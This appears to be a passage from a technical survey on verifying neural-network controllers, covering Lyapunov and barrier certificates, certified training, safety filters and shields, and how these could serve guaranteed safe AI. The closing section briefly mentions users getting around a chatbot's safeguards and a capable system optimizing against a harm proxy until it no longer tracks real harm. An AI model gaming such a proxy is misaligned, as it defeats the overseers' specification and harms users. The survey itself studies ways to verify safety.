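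where φ is a network, R is a trainable matrix, ε is a small positive number, and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. This function is zero at 0 and positive elsewhere for any weights, which leaves only the decrease condition to verify.

### Checking the decrease on a box

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN work on boxes, but the theorem concerns a region that trajectories cannot leave, which is rarely a box. Earlier neural methods proved the decrease on an entire box B and then took the largest set of the form V(x) < ρ that fits inside it. Yang and colleagues instead verify this statement for every x in B:

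V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(x⁺) ≤ (1−κ)V(x) and x⁺ ∈ B.

States with V(x) ≥ ρ satisfy the condition automatically. A state in B with V(x) < ρ moves to another state in B with a smaller V, so the trajectory never leaves this region and the theorem applies.

For the clipped policy with B = [−2, 2] and κ = 0.1, the decrease condition does not hold throughout the box because the plant diverges from any state beyond 1. The condition does hold for ρ = 0.6, which certifies stability from every initial state with |x| below about 0.77.

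The new formulation can also certify more of the box. Yang and colleagues give a two-dimensional example where V(x) = x₁² + x₂² decreases everywhere in a square and no trajectory leaves it. The older method certifies only the disc inside the square, which is 79% of its area. The share falls quickly with dimension, since a ball inside a cube fills 8% of the volume in six dimensions and 1.6% in eight.

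Loose bounds on the network then become a problem. For the two-neuron policy without clipping or disturbance, the linear bounds on [−1, 1] with slope α = ½ place x⁺ between 0.5x − 0.35 and 0.5x + 0.35, which proves |x⁺| < |x| only when |x| is above 0.7. Setting α = 1 lowers this threshold to about 0.41. Better slopes can't remove it, because the gap between the bounds stays positive at x = 0, where the true decrease is zero. Splitting the interval at zero fixes the network's part of the problem, since the bounds on each half then give exactly x⁺ = 0.5x.

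With V(x) = x², the verifier must also bound V(x⁺) − V(x) = 0.25x² − x². If it encloses each square between straight lines separately, the combined upper bound is positive somewhere on [0, b], however small b is. An upper line for −x² that passes through zero at x = 0 cannot slope downward, so it cannot offset the upward slope of the upper line for 0.25x². By halving the piece next to zero ten times, the verifier can prove the decrease down to |x| of about 0.001, but the smaller piece that remains has the same problem.

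There are several ways to deal with these last pieces:

- Use V(x) = |x|, for which the bounds in this example are exact after one cut at zero. Yang and colleagues' verifier favours cuts at the equilibrium for a similar reason.
- Allow a small tolerance. In one of Li and colleagues' code examples, V must shrink by 10% per step up to an error of 10⁻⁶. This proves that V eventually falls to about 10⁻⁵, which for V(x) = x² means |x| of about 0.003.
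- Leave out a small set V(x) < c₁ and prove only that every trajectory enters it and stays there.
- If the closed loop is smooth near the equilibrium, analyse its linear approximation there with a quadratic certificate and bound the error.

With a tolerance or an excluded set, the certificate proves convergence only to a region near the equilibrium. This is usually enough in practice, since sensor noise has a similar effect. Proving the decrease only on a ring, c₁ < V(x) < c₂, gives a weaker result if c₁ is not small. The quadrotor benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe uses random rings of this kind, so solving one of its problems does not by itself prove convergence to the centre.

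### Results on pendulums and quadrotors

Yang and colleagues verified policies for plants with up to eight state variables. The quadrotor policies have only two hidden layers of eight neurons each, and their Lyapunov functions are quadratic. In the hardest case, the aircraft moves in a vertical plane and the policy receives only lidar distances, so a second network estimates the state and the proof must cover four true state variables and four estimation errors. Yang and colleagues describe their results as the first formally verified neural policies of this kind.

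*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) keeps these architectures but changes the training. It applies certified training, described earlier for image classifiers, to the whole box instead of fitting individual counterexamples. The method divides the box into pieces, splits those that remain unproved, and later passes all the pieces to the verifier as a starting point.

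| Plant | State variables | Verification time, Yang and colleagues | Verification time, Shi and colleagues | Share of the box certified by Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 88% |
| Path tracking | 2 | 39 s | 3.0 s | 58% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | No result | 2.7 s | 8.4% |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | No result | 16 s | 0.9% |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 hours | 49 s | 1.0% |
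| Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 0.1% |

The percentages make the certified regions seem narrower than they are, because volume shrinks quickly with dimension. In six dimensions, a box scaled down to 1% of its volume keeps 46% of its width along each axis. Volume can also exaggerate improvements. For the lidar quadrotor, Shi and colleagues certify a region with 164 times the volume of Yang and colleagues' region, but only about 1.9 times the width along each axis. Even so, the certified regions cover far less than the intended operating range. For the quadrotors, training aimed to cover a tenth of the box.

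The faster verification also comes partly from longer training. For the six-variable quadrotor, training took 1.5 hours instead of 8 minutes, so the total time was slightly longer than before. For the lidar version, the total time fell from 9 hours to 2.8 hours. Li and colleagues' tutorial reports a smaller speedup for the quadrotor, with verification five times as fast.

State dimension seems to limit these methods more than network size does. The verifier examined only 12 pieces for the pendulum policy, which has more hidden layers than the quadrotor policies, but 154 million for the six-variable quadrotor and 2.7 billion for the lidar version. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), which tests a faster verifier on six systems with disturbances, also concludes that the computation required grows rapidly with dimension and can eventually make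 verification intractable.

Coding errors are another risk. In 2023, Junlin Wu and colleagues reported a verified policy for the vertical take-off aircraft, but Yang and colleagues found that the code used the smallest coordinate of the state where it should have used the largest. The verifier had therefore skipped part of the intended region. After Wu and colleagues corrected the code, training no longer succeeded for this aircraft.

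### Continuous time and larger regions

In continuous time, the decrease condition becomes ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0, where f gives the state's rate of change. The verifier must also bound the gradient of V and check that the state moves inward wherever the certified region touches the side of the box.

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses Zubov's function W to train neural policies. An ordinary Lyapunov function may certify only a small part of the region of attraction, whereas W approaches 1 exactly at that region's edge. The method samples states on both sides of the estimated edge, follows the trajectories that converge, and enlarges the training box to contain them. It then removes the remaining counterexamples and verifies the result with an extended version of α,β-CROWN.

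The certified regions are 5 to 150,000 times as large in volume as those of earlier methods. In six dimensions, even a factor of 150,000 would make a region only about seven times as wide along each axis. Verification is 40 to 10,000 times as fast as with the SMT solver dReal. A learned W still needs a proof, because a network that only approximately satisfies Zubov's equation may put the edge of the region of attraction in the wrong place.

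Yarbrough and colleagues make the certificate simpler to check by using a ReLU network as the Lyapunov function V, so its gradient is constant on each linear piece. Their program lists all the pieces, tests whether V is positive at their corners, and checks the decrease on each piece separately. It lists the pieces more than 150 times as fast as competing tools.

*SCORE* (2026) replaces worst-case proof with statistical sampling to handle systems with more dimensions. In a ten-minute test, networks trained on Zubov's equation and checked by an SMT solver handled only two dimensions, while SCORE completed a system with 500. This shows that the sampling scales well, but the larger system was linear, so the matrix test from the start of this section could have established its stability exactly.

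### Quadratic constraints

Restricting the form of the proof can make the stability test convex again. He Yin, Peter Seiler and Murat Arcak (2021) separate a network's activations from its linear operations and describe each activation by a quadratic inequality. They look for a quadratic function V that decreases for every activation output these inequalities allow. For a fixed policy, the search is a linear matrix inequality whose unknowns are V's matrix P and a nonnegative multiplier for each activation constraint.

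Take the smooth policy u = −0.7·tanh(x) without disturbance. If |x| ≤ 3, the output w = tanh(x) lies between 0.33x and x, which is the same as

(w − 0.33x)(x − w) ≥ 0.

The next state is x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.7w. If w lies between these two lines, x⁺ lies between 0.5x and 0.97x, so V(x) = x² decreases. The bound has to be local because tanh(x) is tiny compared with x when x is very large. A global bound would therefore have w = 0 as its lower line, and the test would have to cover x⁺ = 1.2x, for which V increases. In this one-variable example, the local test can certify nearly the whole region of attraction, which ends at |x| ≈ 3.49.

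With more neurons, the test can be very conservative. In the two-neuron ReLU policy, the neurons output w₁ = ReLU(x) and w₂ = ReLU(−x). The standard inequalities, w₁(x − w₁) ≥ 0 and w₂(−x − w₂) ≥ 0, allow both neurons to output zero at any x, which would leave the unstable plant without control. The test therefore fails to certify this network, even though the network computes the same function as a linear policy that passes easily.

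Inequalities that link the neurons fix this case. ReLU also satisfies w₁w₂ ≥ 0, (w₁ − x)(w₂ + x) ≥ 0, w₁(w₁ − x) = 0 and w₂(w₂ + x) = 0. Expanding the square and substituting these facts gives

(w₁ − w₂ − x)² = −(w₁ − x)(w₂ + x) − w₁w₂ ≤ 0.

A square cannot be negative, so w₁ − w₂ must equal x. The test then recovers x⁺ = 0.5x exactly, without splitting the box. But the number of such pairs grows quadratically with the number of neurons.

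Yin, Seiler and Arcak's method covers linear plants with additional uncertain or nonlinear parts, as long as quadratic inequalities can describe those parts. Their examples are an inverted pendulum and the steering of a car. The method does not divide the state space into pieces, so extra state variables increase its computation much less than they do for branch and bound. However, the certified region is always an ellipsoid, and the test can fail on a stable system if the inequalities are too loose. The matrix in the test also grows with the number of neurons, which makes the method impractical for large networks.

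### Policies that are stable by construction

Some networks satisfy a stability condition for every choice of weights, so training cannot break it. A simple example is a memory variable z that follows z⁺ = tanh(θ)·z + input. Whatever value training gives θ, the factor tanh(θ) lies between −1 and 1, so the effect of old inputs fades.

*Recurrent equilibrium networks*, which Max Revay, Ruigang Wang and Ian Manchester introduced in 2021, extend this idea to networks with many neurons and internal memory. A formula turns any list of numbers into weights that satisfy a matrix inequality like the ones above. Two copies of the network that start with different memories but receive the same inputs therefore converge to the same behaviour. The formula can also limit the network's *gain*, the largest factor by which it amplifies its input. Engineers can train such a network by ordinary gradient descent,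 without separate verification.

A stable network does not by itself make the closed loop stable. A policy that always outputs zero is perfectly stable, but the running plant still diverges under it. The *Youla parametrization*, which control theorists developed for linear systems in the 1970s, solves this by starting from a policy that already stabilizes the plant. In the running example, the new action is

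u = −0.7x + q,

where q is the output of a stable network whose inputs are past disturbances. The policy recovers these disturbances from the observed states, as in Goulart and Kerrigan's disturbance feedback. The closed loop becomes x⁺ = 0.5x + q + w. Since q does not depend on the state, it can't create a new feedback loop. If the disturbances stop, q fades and the state returns to zero, provided the network gives zero output for zero input.

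For linear plants, this approach need not be conservative, because every stabilizing policy has a representation of this form. In 2021, Wang, Manchester and colleagues combined this representation with recurrent equilibrium networks to search over nonlinear policies, including policies with access to only part of the state. Luca Furieri and colleagues extended the idea in 2022 to nonlinear plants that are already stable or have a stabilizing base policy. For an unstable nonlinear plant, finding that base policy may be the hardest part.

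The guarantee also depends on the model's accuracy. If the plant's true coefficient is 1.3 instead of 1.2, the recovered disturbance is w + 0.1x, so the network's input depends on the state. The closed loop remains stable if the network's gain is below 4. A recurrent equilibrium network can enforce such a limit during training, but the engineer has to know how wrong the model might be.

Building stability into a learned model of the plant gives a different kind of guarantee. Drgoňa and colleagues describe models that keep the factors of a learned linear operator within limits so that the models' predictions cannot diverge. One version uses a training penalty to make two of the matrices orthogonal, which ensures stability only if they end up close enough to orthogonal. A model that must be stable cannot represent an unstable plant such as x⁺ = 1.2x. Drgoňa and colleagues also warn that networks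 designed to respect energy conservation do not automatically have a stable equilibrium.

Actuator limits also restrict stable-by-construction policies. The Youla argument for the running example assumes that the plant receives the full action −0.7x + q. With |u| ≤ 0.2, no policy can bring the plant back from a state beyond 1. The engineer then has to certify a region of attraction again, with a method that accounts for the clipped action.

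## Barrier certificates and run-time safety filters

Many safety requirements are met as long as the state stays out of a dangerous region, even if it never converges. In the running example without disturbance, the policy u = −0.2x gives x⁺ = x, so the state never moves. No Lyapunov function can decrease along this closed loop, but a state that starts in [−1, 1] stays there. A *barrier certificate* proves this weaker property for all time.

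### One step that covers all later steps

A barrier certificate is a function B of the state with three properties:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state.
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x⁺) ≤ 0 for every allowed disturbance.

The last property makes the set of states with B(x) ≤ 0 *forward invariant*, meaning that a closed loop that starts in the set never leaves it. As with a Lyapunov certificate, checking a single step covers all later ones. The proof doesn't require computing a reachable set, so no over-approximation builds up over time.

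For the linear policy u = −0.7x and its two-neuron copy, B(x) = |x| − 1 is a barrier certificate because |x| ≤ 1 implies |x⁺| ≤ 0.6. The looser linear bound from earlier, |x⁺| ≤ 0.95, is also enough to verify this. The Lyapunov condition was harder to check because the decrease shrinks to zero at the equilibrium, whereas the barrier condition holds with a margin of at least 0.05 throughout the interval.

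Search methods usually impose the stricter condition B(x⁺) ≤ B(x), because it is linear in B. The function |x| − 1 fails this condition because a disturbance can move the state from 0 to 0.1, but max(|x|, 0.2) − 1 satisfies it. In continuous time, only the boundary of the set matters. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) bases this on Nagumo's theorem, under which a set with a smooth boundary is invariant if the state's velocity never points outward on that boundary.

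Every safe closed loop has a barrier certificate, because the function B can be −1 at the states the loop can reach and 1 everywhere else. But writing down that function requires the exact reachable set. A practical search covers only functions of a chosen form and may miss every valid certificate.

Samari and colleagues describe a relaxation called *k-induction*, which lets B rise by a limited amount on some steps as long as it has no net rise over any k consecutive steps. This helps with the two-variable plant from the previous section, where x₁² + x₂² can rise from 1 to 4.25 in a single step but falls over any five steps. With k-induction, the engineer must leave enough room between the initial and unsafe sets for the temporary rise.

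### Random disturbances

If the disturbance is normally distributed, no policy can keep the running state within [−1, 1] forever, because a large enough disturbance eventually occurs. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) cites a 2023 paper by So, Clark and Fan that found a related mistake: one stochastic version of barrier functions does not give the almost-sure safety attributed to it.

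A stochastic certificate bounds a probability instead. It is a nonnegative function V whose expected value never rises from one step to the next, so its values along a trajectory form a *supermartingale*. If V starts at 1, the probability that it ever reaches β is at most 1/β. For the same reason, a gambler who starts with one coin in a fair or unfavourable game has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20.

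*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) uses a certificate function V to show that a system reaches a goal before it enters an unsafe set. V must be at most 1 on the initial set and at least β on the unsafe set, and its expected value must fall at each step until the system reaches either the goal or the unsafe set. The system then succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/β, so β = 20 gives 95%. The guarantee can cover an unlimited horizon because the task ends at the goal.

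When there is no goal to reach, the usual theorem bounds the probability that V reaches β within T steps by (V(x₀) + cT)/β, where x₀ is the initial state and c is the most that the expected value of V can rise per step. Suppose the running example has the linear policy and normal disturbances with variance 1/300, the same as the uniform disturbance on [−0.1, 0.1]. With V(x) = x², c is 1/300 and β is 1, so the probability of leaving [−1, 1] within 100 steps from x = 0 is at most 1/3. With V(x) = e^(75x²), c is about 0.41 and β is e⁷⁵, and the bound falls below 10⁻³⁰. Both certificates are valid, but the quadratic one is almost useless, which is one reason to use flexible functions such as neural networks as certificates.

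A related test can run while the system operates. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) evaluates monitors on 16 pairs of neural controllers and certificates, each without added disturbance and at three levels of added disturbance. Such a monitor tracks a hypothetical bet against the certificate's condition and raises an alarm when the stake has grown 20-fold. If the condition holds, the stake is itself a supermartingale, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%.

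### Certificates that cover every state

Sum-of-squares methods also produce barrier certificates for polynomial systems, with the same strengths and limits as for Lyapunov functions. A ReLU policy is not a polynomial, so the engineer has to either replace it with a polynomial plus an error bound or treat each pattern of active neurons separately.

A neural certificate avoids the restriction to polynomials but needs a verifier. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) reports that linear bounds outperform SMT solvers on this task and handle much larger networks.

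Kong, Escobar and colleagues apply certified training to stochastic certificates. Their program divides the state space into cells, and the loss sums the violations that each cell's bounds allow, so a loss of zero proves the certificate valid. The program splits cells where a bound is too loose and merges neighbours that pass easily. It trained a policy and certificate together for four systems with two or three state variables, each with a guaranteed success probability of 95%. The hardest, a model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, took 23 hours.

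The number of cells limits the method. The times below are for certifying a system whose random disturbance is proportional to its state. The last column shows a variant that samples a million states instead of dividing the state space into cells.

| State variables | Cells | Time with cells | Time with samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 s | 92 s |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes | 93 s |
| 4 | 61,228 | 1.2 hours | 31 s |
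| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours | 31 s |
| 10 | Not attempted | Not attempted | 94 s |

Engineers sometimes change the policy to make a proof feasible. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) study a simpler version of the spacecraft docking task that the reachability tools could not verify. They cut each of the policy's two hidden layers from 256 neurons to 20, replaced tanh with ReLU and reduced the starting distance from 150 metres to 5. They then trained a certificate together with the policy, and the verifier Marabou proved that the spacecraft docks without exceeding its speed limit. They also tried reachable sets on this easier version, but those attempts failed. When they divided the space into a grid, for example, the over-approximation produced paths out of the grid from every cell.

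### Certificates that cover most samples

The sampled variant in the table freezes every layer of the certificate except the last, so V is linear in the remaining weights and the search becomes a linear program. Because this program is convex, the convex scenario theorem applies. With a million sampled states and δ = 10⁻⁹, the conditions hold everywhere except in a region covering at most 0.013% of the ten-dimensional space.

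This statement is much weaker than it seems, because in ten dimensions a box with 0.013% of the volume can be 41% as wide as the whole space along every axis. The theorem does not show that trajectories avoid this region, so the reported success probability of 99.9994% holds only if the conditions are also true there. Kong, Escobar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Sampling whole trajectories avoids this gap because the guarantee then applies directly to trajectories. In *Data-driven certificate synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2026) train a neural certificate V on 1,000 simulated trajectories of T steps each. V must be at most zero on the initial set and positive on the unsafe set. It may rise at each step, as long as T such rises add up to less than the difference between its highest initial value and its lowest unsafe value.

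The training method keeps a small set of trajectories and normally follows the gradient for the one with the highest loss. It adds a trajectory from outside the set only if that trajectory's loss is at least as high and its gradient doesn't point in a similar direction. The final set is a compression set, so the compression bound applies. If some trajectories still violate the conditions, the method sets the compression set aside and trains again on the rest. The trajectories it sets aside also count toward the bound.

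On a system with two state variables and T = 100, this gave a risk bound of 5.2% at δ = 10⁻⁵ and took 2.2 hours. No violations occurred in fresh tests. On an easier system with eight state variables, it gave a bound of 1.9% in under a second. When some trajectories were unsafe, the bound rose to 38.8%, although the measured risk was 1.1%.

Checking directly whether the trajectories are safe gives a better bound. In the first experiment, this took seven seconds and gave a bound of 1.8%. An earlier version of the paper, *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (2025), used the binomial formula for held-out tests and got 1.1%. The learned certificate also covers only T steps, so it loses the main advantage of a barrier certificate. Its conditions on the initial and unsafe sets are checked only at a dense grid of points, not proved. Rickard and colleagues argue that a certificate is still useful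 as a step toward designing controllers.

They also compare their method with one by Ameneh Nejati and colleagues, which uses samples to prove safety for every state and needs a limit on how fast the system's behaviour changes between samples. For a motor with two state variables, Nejati's method took 257,149 samples at 99% confidence, while theirs used 1,000 trajectories to show a risk of at most 1%. With four state variables, the worst-case proof had practically no confidence even with 10¹⁹ samples.

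### Correcting the action instead of proving the network

A *safety filter* leaves the network unproved. It sits between the policy and the plant, checks each proposed action and changes it if necessary. In the running example, the state stays within [−1, 1] under every disturbance if the action v that reaches the plant satisfies |1.2x + v| ≤ 0.9. When the policy proposes u, the filter solves

minimize (v − u)² subject to |1.2x + v| ≤ 0.9.

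At x = 0.9, the allowed actions range from −1.98 to −0.18. The filter therefore changes a proposed action of 0 to −0.18, and the next state is between 0.8 and 1. At x = 0.5, it would leave the same proposal unchanged.

The proof of safety uses only the constraint on v, so it holds for any policy behind the filter, including a linear gain, a network with a billion weights, a policy that is still learning or one that an attacker wrote. The guarantee survives the move to neural policies well because it depends on the filter, its model of the plant and its safe set, not on the policy. The filter's problem is convex in the action even when the policy is nonconvex in its weights.

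Wang and colleagues describe the general version for continuous time. A *control barrier function* h is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. At every state in the set, some action must satisfy

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin h may shrink, but more slowly as it gets smaller, and at the boundary it can't shrink at all. If the action enters the plant's equations linearly, as a force or torque often does, this condition is linear in u. The filter is then a small quadratic program that a computer can solve at every control update.

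In discrete time, the condition limits h(x⁺), and the problem is generally nonconvex. Suppose the example plant must instead stay outside [−1, 1], for example to avoid an obstacle. At x = 1.25, the safe actions are those above −0.4, which keep the state on the same side, and those below −2.6, which make it jump to the other side, so the average of two safe actions can be unsafe.

Some simpler filters let the policy act freely until the state reaches the edge of the safe set, then switch to a fallback policy. This interferes as rarely as possible, but Wang and colleagues warn that repeated switching at the edge can make the motion jerky.

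### When no safe action exists

Suppose the actuator in the running example can only deliver |u| ≤ 0.25. At x = 1, the filter needs an action of −0.3 or lower, so no available action is safe. The best one, −0.25, still allows the state to reach 1.05.

The filter can cause this problem itself if it doesn't account for the limit. At x = 0.7, a proposed action of 0 satisfies the original constraint, and a full disturbance takes the state to 0.94. The filter's first correction, −0.228, also satisfies the constraint but comes too late, because another full disturbance takes the state to exactly 1, where the filter has no solution.

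The solution is to use a smaller safe set. An interval [−r, r] is safe if full braking at its edge can offset the worst disturbance:

1.2r − 0.25 + 0.1 ≤ r, or r ≤ 0.75.

The filter must therefore enforce |1.2x + v| ≤ 0.65, which keeps the state within [−0.75, 0.75]. At x = 0.7, for example, it changes the action from 0 to −0.19. Beyond 0.75, the worst disturbances eventually push the state past 1 under any policy.

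In more complicated systems, finding this set is usually the hardest part of the design. A common method, the *high-order control barrier function*, handles constraints on position when the policy controls only acceleration. For a vehicle heading toward a wall, it might require the speed in metres per second to be at most twice the distance to the wall in metres. At 0.8 metres from the wall, this permits a speed of 1.5 metres per second. If the brakes can deliver only 1 metre per second squared, the vehicle needs 1.125 metres to stop, so it hits the wall. Wang and colleagues find the same flaw on a simulated race track, where this method marks many unsafe states as safe.

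Hamilton–Jacobi reachability accounts for actuator limits and gives the largest safe set, up to the accuracy of its grid. For the race car, which has five state variables, the grid has 159 million points. Learned versions can handle more variables, but a filter built on a learned safe set is only as reliable as the proof that the set is invariant.

### Predictive filters

A *predictive safety filter* needs only a small safe set to be known in advance. Before it accepts an action, it searches for a plan that starts with that action, respects every limit and ends in the safe set. If it finds none, it makes the smallest change to the action that allows such a plan. A plan found at one step can serve as the fallback at the next.

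With the actuator limit of 0.25, suppose the engineer knows only that the linear policy keeps the running state within [−0.2, 0.2]. If plans can react to each disturbance as it arrives, the filter works from any |x| ≤ 0.53 with a horizon of 5 steps. This bound rises to 0.66 with 10 steps and 0.74 with 20, almost the full 0.75. A longer horizon enlarges the safe set but requires solving a larger problem at every control update. That problem is convex for linear plants with convex limits, but generally not for nonlinear plants or with obstacles.

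A policy can be safe and still fail to complete its task. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) tests filters on a simulated car that can park in any of four places. In 50 scenarios, a wall blocks the policy's preferred route. With a standard filter that follows only this route, the car stopped near the wall and never parked. The paper's proposed filter considers all four routes at once. With this filter and a planning horizon of two seconds, the car parked in 99 of 100 scenarios, including those without the wall, and had no collisions. Safety is relatively easy in this test, since the obstacles don't move and the model lets the car stop within a tenth of a second.

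Jun and Joa also prove an upper bound on how much a filter can reduce the total reward, but the bound quickly becomes vacuous. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the discounted total can't exceed 100. Yet the theorem allows a loss of 1,400 even when no single action changes the expected total by more than 1 and the filter changes the policy by a KL divergence of only 0.01.

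### Shields and control envelopes

Computer scientists often call a safety filter a *shield*, especially when it blocks actions that violate a logical rule. Such rules can come from a *control envelope*, which specifies the safe actions for each state without choosing among them. For a car following another, the envelope might always allow full braking but allow other accelerations only if the gap is large enough. Engineers can use differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine programs with differential equations, to prove that an envelope is safe for unlimited time.

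A shield checks the envelope's rule each time the policy acts. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents VerSAILLE, a method for proving in advance that the network always follows the rule. VerSAILLE uses a verifier to check whether the envelope's invariant set contains any state in which the network would take a forbidden action. If there is none, the envelope's safety proof also applies to the closed loop.

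In the running example without the actuator limit, the envelope is |1.2x + u| ≤ 0.9 for |x| ≤ 1. Linear bounds with slope α = ½ give |1.2x + u| ≤ 0.85 for the two-neuron policy, so one pass of the verifier proves that this policy never needs its filter. The verifier only needs to analyze the network because the envelope's proof already covers the plant and its behavior over time.

Real envelopes often contain polynomial conditions, which most network verifiers can't handle. Teuber and colleagues enclose the polynomials between piecewise linear functions, divide the problem into queries that a standard verifier accepts, and check each apparent counterexample against the original condition. Their main experiment takes about 19,000 queries, while a simpler division could produce up to 39 trillion.

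The networks in that experiment tell pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Each has 270 ReLU neurons and is used after a particular previous instruction. Teuber and colleagues use an envelope that Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues had already proved safe, and they assume that the other aircraft flies level. Two of the eight networks passed verification, each in under half an hour. The other six were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples. In one counterexample, the network reverses an earlier instruction to climb, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. When the other aircraft could also climb or descend, the two networks that had passed were unsafe as well.

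They also trained a network to steer a Zeppelin in changing wind. The network performed very well on average, but the verifier proved it unsafe in large parts of the state space because of unlikely gusts. A held-out test with typical wind could easily have missed this.

The counterexample regions can guide retraining or show where a fallback controller has to take over. VerSAILLE still requires a proved envelope, and its proofs don't scale to very large networks. A shield built from the same envelope works for a network of any size, but it has to run for as long as the system does.

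### Errors in the model and the sensors

An error in a filter's model can make its corrections unsafe. If the plant's true coefficient is 1.3 instead of 1.2, the corrected action of −0.18 at x = 0.9 lets the state reach 1.09. To cover every coefficient up to 1.3, the filter would have to apply −0.27. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, note that even small deviations can leave a predictive filter without a feasible plan. They add a backup problem that always has a solution because it penalizes violations instead of forbidding them. They prove that it guides the state back toward the region where the original filter works, though violations can occur before the state gets there.

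Measurement errors have a similar effect. If the sensor reads 0.9 but can be wrong by 0.05, the true state may be 0.95, and the filter must apply −0.24 instead of −0.18. When the sensors measure only part of the state, the filter also needs a bound on its estimation error. *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems* (2022) develops what its authors believed was the first predictive filter for this case.

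For a robot with a camera, a neural network may estimate the state. The filter's guarantee then holds for any policy, but it depends on a proven error bound for the vision network, whose input can have thousands of pixels.

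## What the surviving guarantees can supply to guaranteed safe AI

A safety filter's proof uses a model of the plant, a set of safe states and a check on every action, but almost no information about the policy. Proposals for *guaranteed safe AI* extend this approach from controllers to AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave these proposals a common definition and argued that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers may miss failures that users or attackers later find. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

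### World model, specification and verifier

The framework has three parts. The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the running example, the world model is x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, the specification might be that x stays within [−1, 1], and the verifier is the program that bounds the next state.

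The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. It also has to handle both *Bayesian* and *Knightian* uncertainty. Bayesian uncertainty has probabilities attached, as when w is uniform on [−0.1, 0.1], and leads to probabilistic guarantees. Knightian uncertainty has no probabilities, as when the engineer knows only that |w| ≤ 0.1, and leads to worst-case guarantees.

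Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. For world models, level 0 leaves the assumptions implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a learned black-box simulator, level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model formally verified against the laws of physics. The highest level, 5, requires no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. The statement that the two-neuron policy never outputs more than 0.7 on [−1, 1] is at level 5 because it concerns only the network. Most safety requirements concern outcomes, so they need a world model.

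Specifications range from level 0 (none) to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. At level 2, a black-box AI interprets rules written in ordinary language. Level 3 specifications are hand-written formal rules for limited properties, and nearly all the control proofs in the earlier sections use them.

The verifier scale runs to 10. Levels 1 to 5 are increasingly thorough tests, and levels 6 and 7 would cover every case if they ran forever. A level 8 verifier can stop after a finite time and report how much it has left uncovered. Level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure, which can be a proof that the probability is zero. Level 10 also requires that people can read and check the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees.

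### Which guarantees could serve as the verifier

Most of the guarantees that carry over to neural policies could fill the verifier's role, but for very different systems.

| Guarantee | Statement it can prove | Size of system so far |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test or compression bound | Random runs fail at a rate of at most ε, with confidence 1−δ | Any network that engineers can run (or, for compression, retrain) often enough |
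| Reachable tube | No failure before time T | 12 state variables, about a thousand neurons |
| Lyapunov certificate | Convergence from a stated region | 8 state variables, a few dozen neurons |
| Barrier certificate | No failure at any time, or a bound on its probability | 4 state variables, 40 neurons |
| Safety filter | No failure at any time | Any network, but only plants with a known safe set |

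The bottom four rows reach level 9 when the verifier is sound and the proof covers the whole region. The table omits the convex scenario theorem because it fails for network weights, though it can still certify a single threshold for a finished network.

Dalrymple and colleagues regard testing as inadequate because future cases may differ from the test cases. But if the engineer draws the held-out test runs from the world model, the binomial bound is a guarantee relative to that model, as the definition requires. Apart from the small probability δ of a misleading sample, the bound meets level 9 for a network of any size. The limits described earlier for rare failures and attackers still apply. The bound also requires a probability for everything uncertain, so it cannot handle Knightian uncertainty.

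### Network size, the plant and the specification

The neural controller in the quadrotor benchmark has about 9,400 weights. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion, almost 20 million times as many. This difference in size is one obstacle to guarantees for general-purpose AI. General-purpose AI also lacks a plant model and a formal specification, and these obstacles may be harder to overcome.

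A very large network can have a strong guarantee if the plant and the requirement are simple, as when a safety filter corrects its actions on the running plant, but even a tiny network may have no useful guarantee. For example, if a program with ten weights chooses which news stories people see, a verifier could compute its output for every possible input. The verifier still couldn't prove that the program won't polarize its readers, because no equation predicts how they will react and "polarize" has no agreed formal definition.

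A chatbot presents all three obstacles. Its plant includes the user and whatever the user does with the answer. Its specification might be that it never gives harmful advice, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that formalizing this would require a very detailed world model. They consider requiring instead that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, though the verifier would then need a reliable way to read beliefs from a network. A simpler proxy for harm may stop tracking real harm once a capable system optimizes against it.

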